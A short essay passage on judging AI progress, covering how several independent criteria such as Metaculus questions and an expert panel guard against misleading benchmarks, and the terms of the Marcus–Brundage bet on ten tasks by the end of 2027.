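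Forecasters can reduce the risk of a misleading criterion by using several that are unlikely to fail in the same way. Training a system to build model cars won't help it write a legal brief, and a panel of experts can discount a robot that can build only one kind of toy. If a system passed Metaculus's tests and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still voted no, the panelists could explain what was missing, and someone could turn their explanation into the next question.

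Marcus and Brundage's bet also combines very different tasks, ten in all. It leaves a good deal to judgement, because people disagree about which books deserve a Pulitzer Prize. But both men accepted the list, the threshold of eight tasks and the deadline before they knew what systems such as Astra could do. Brundage will lose the bet if AI has managed only seven of the tasks when 2027 ends, even if he still believes he was right about where AI was heading.
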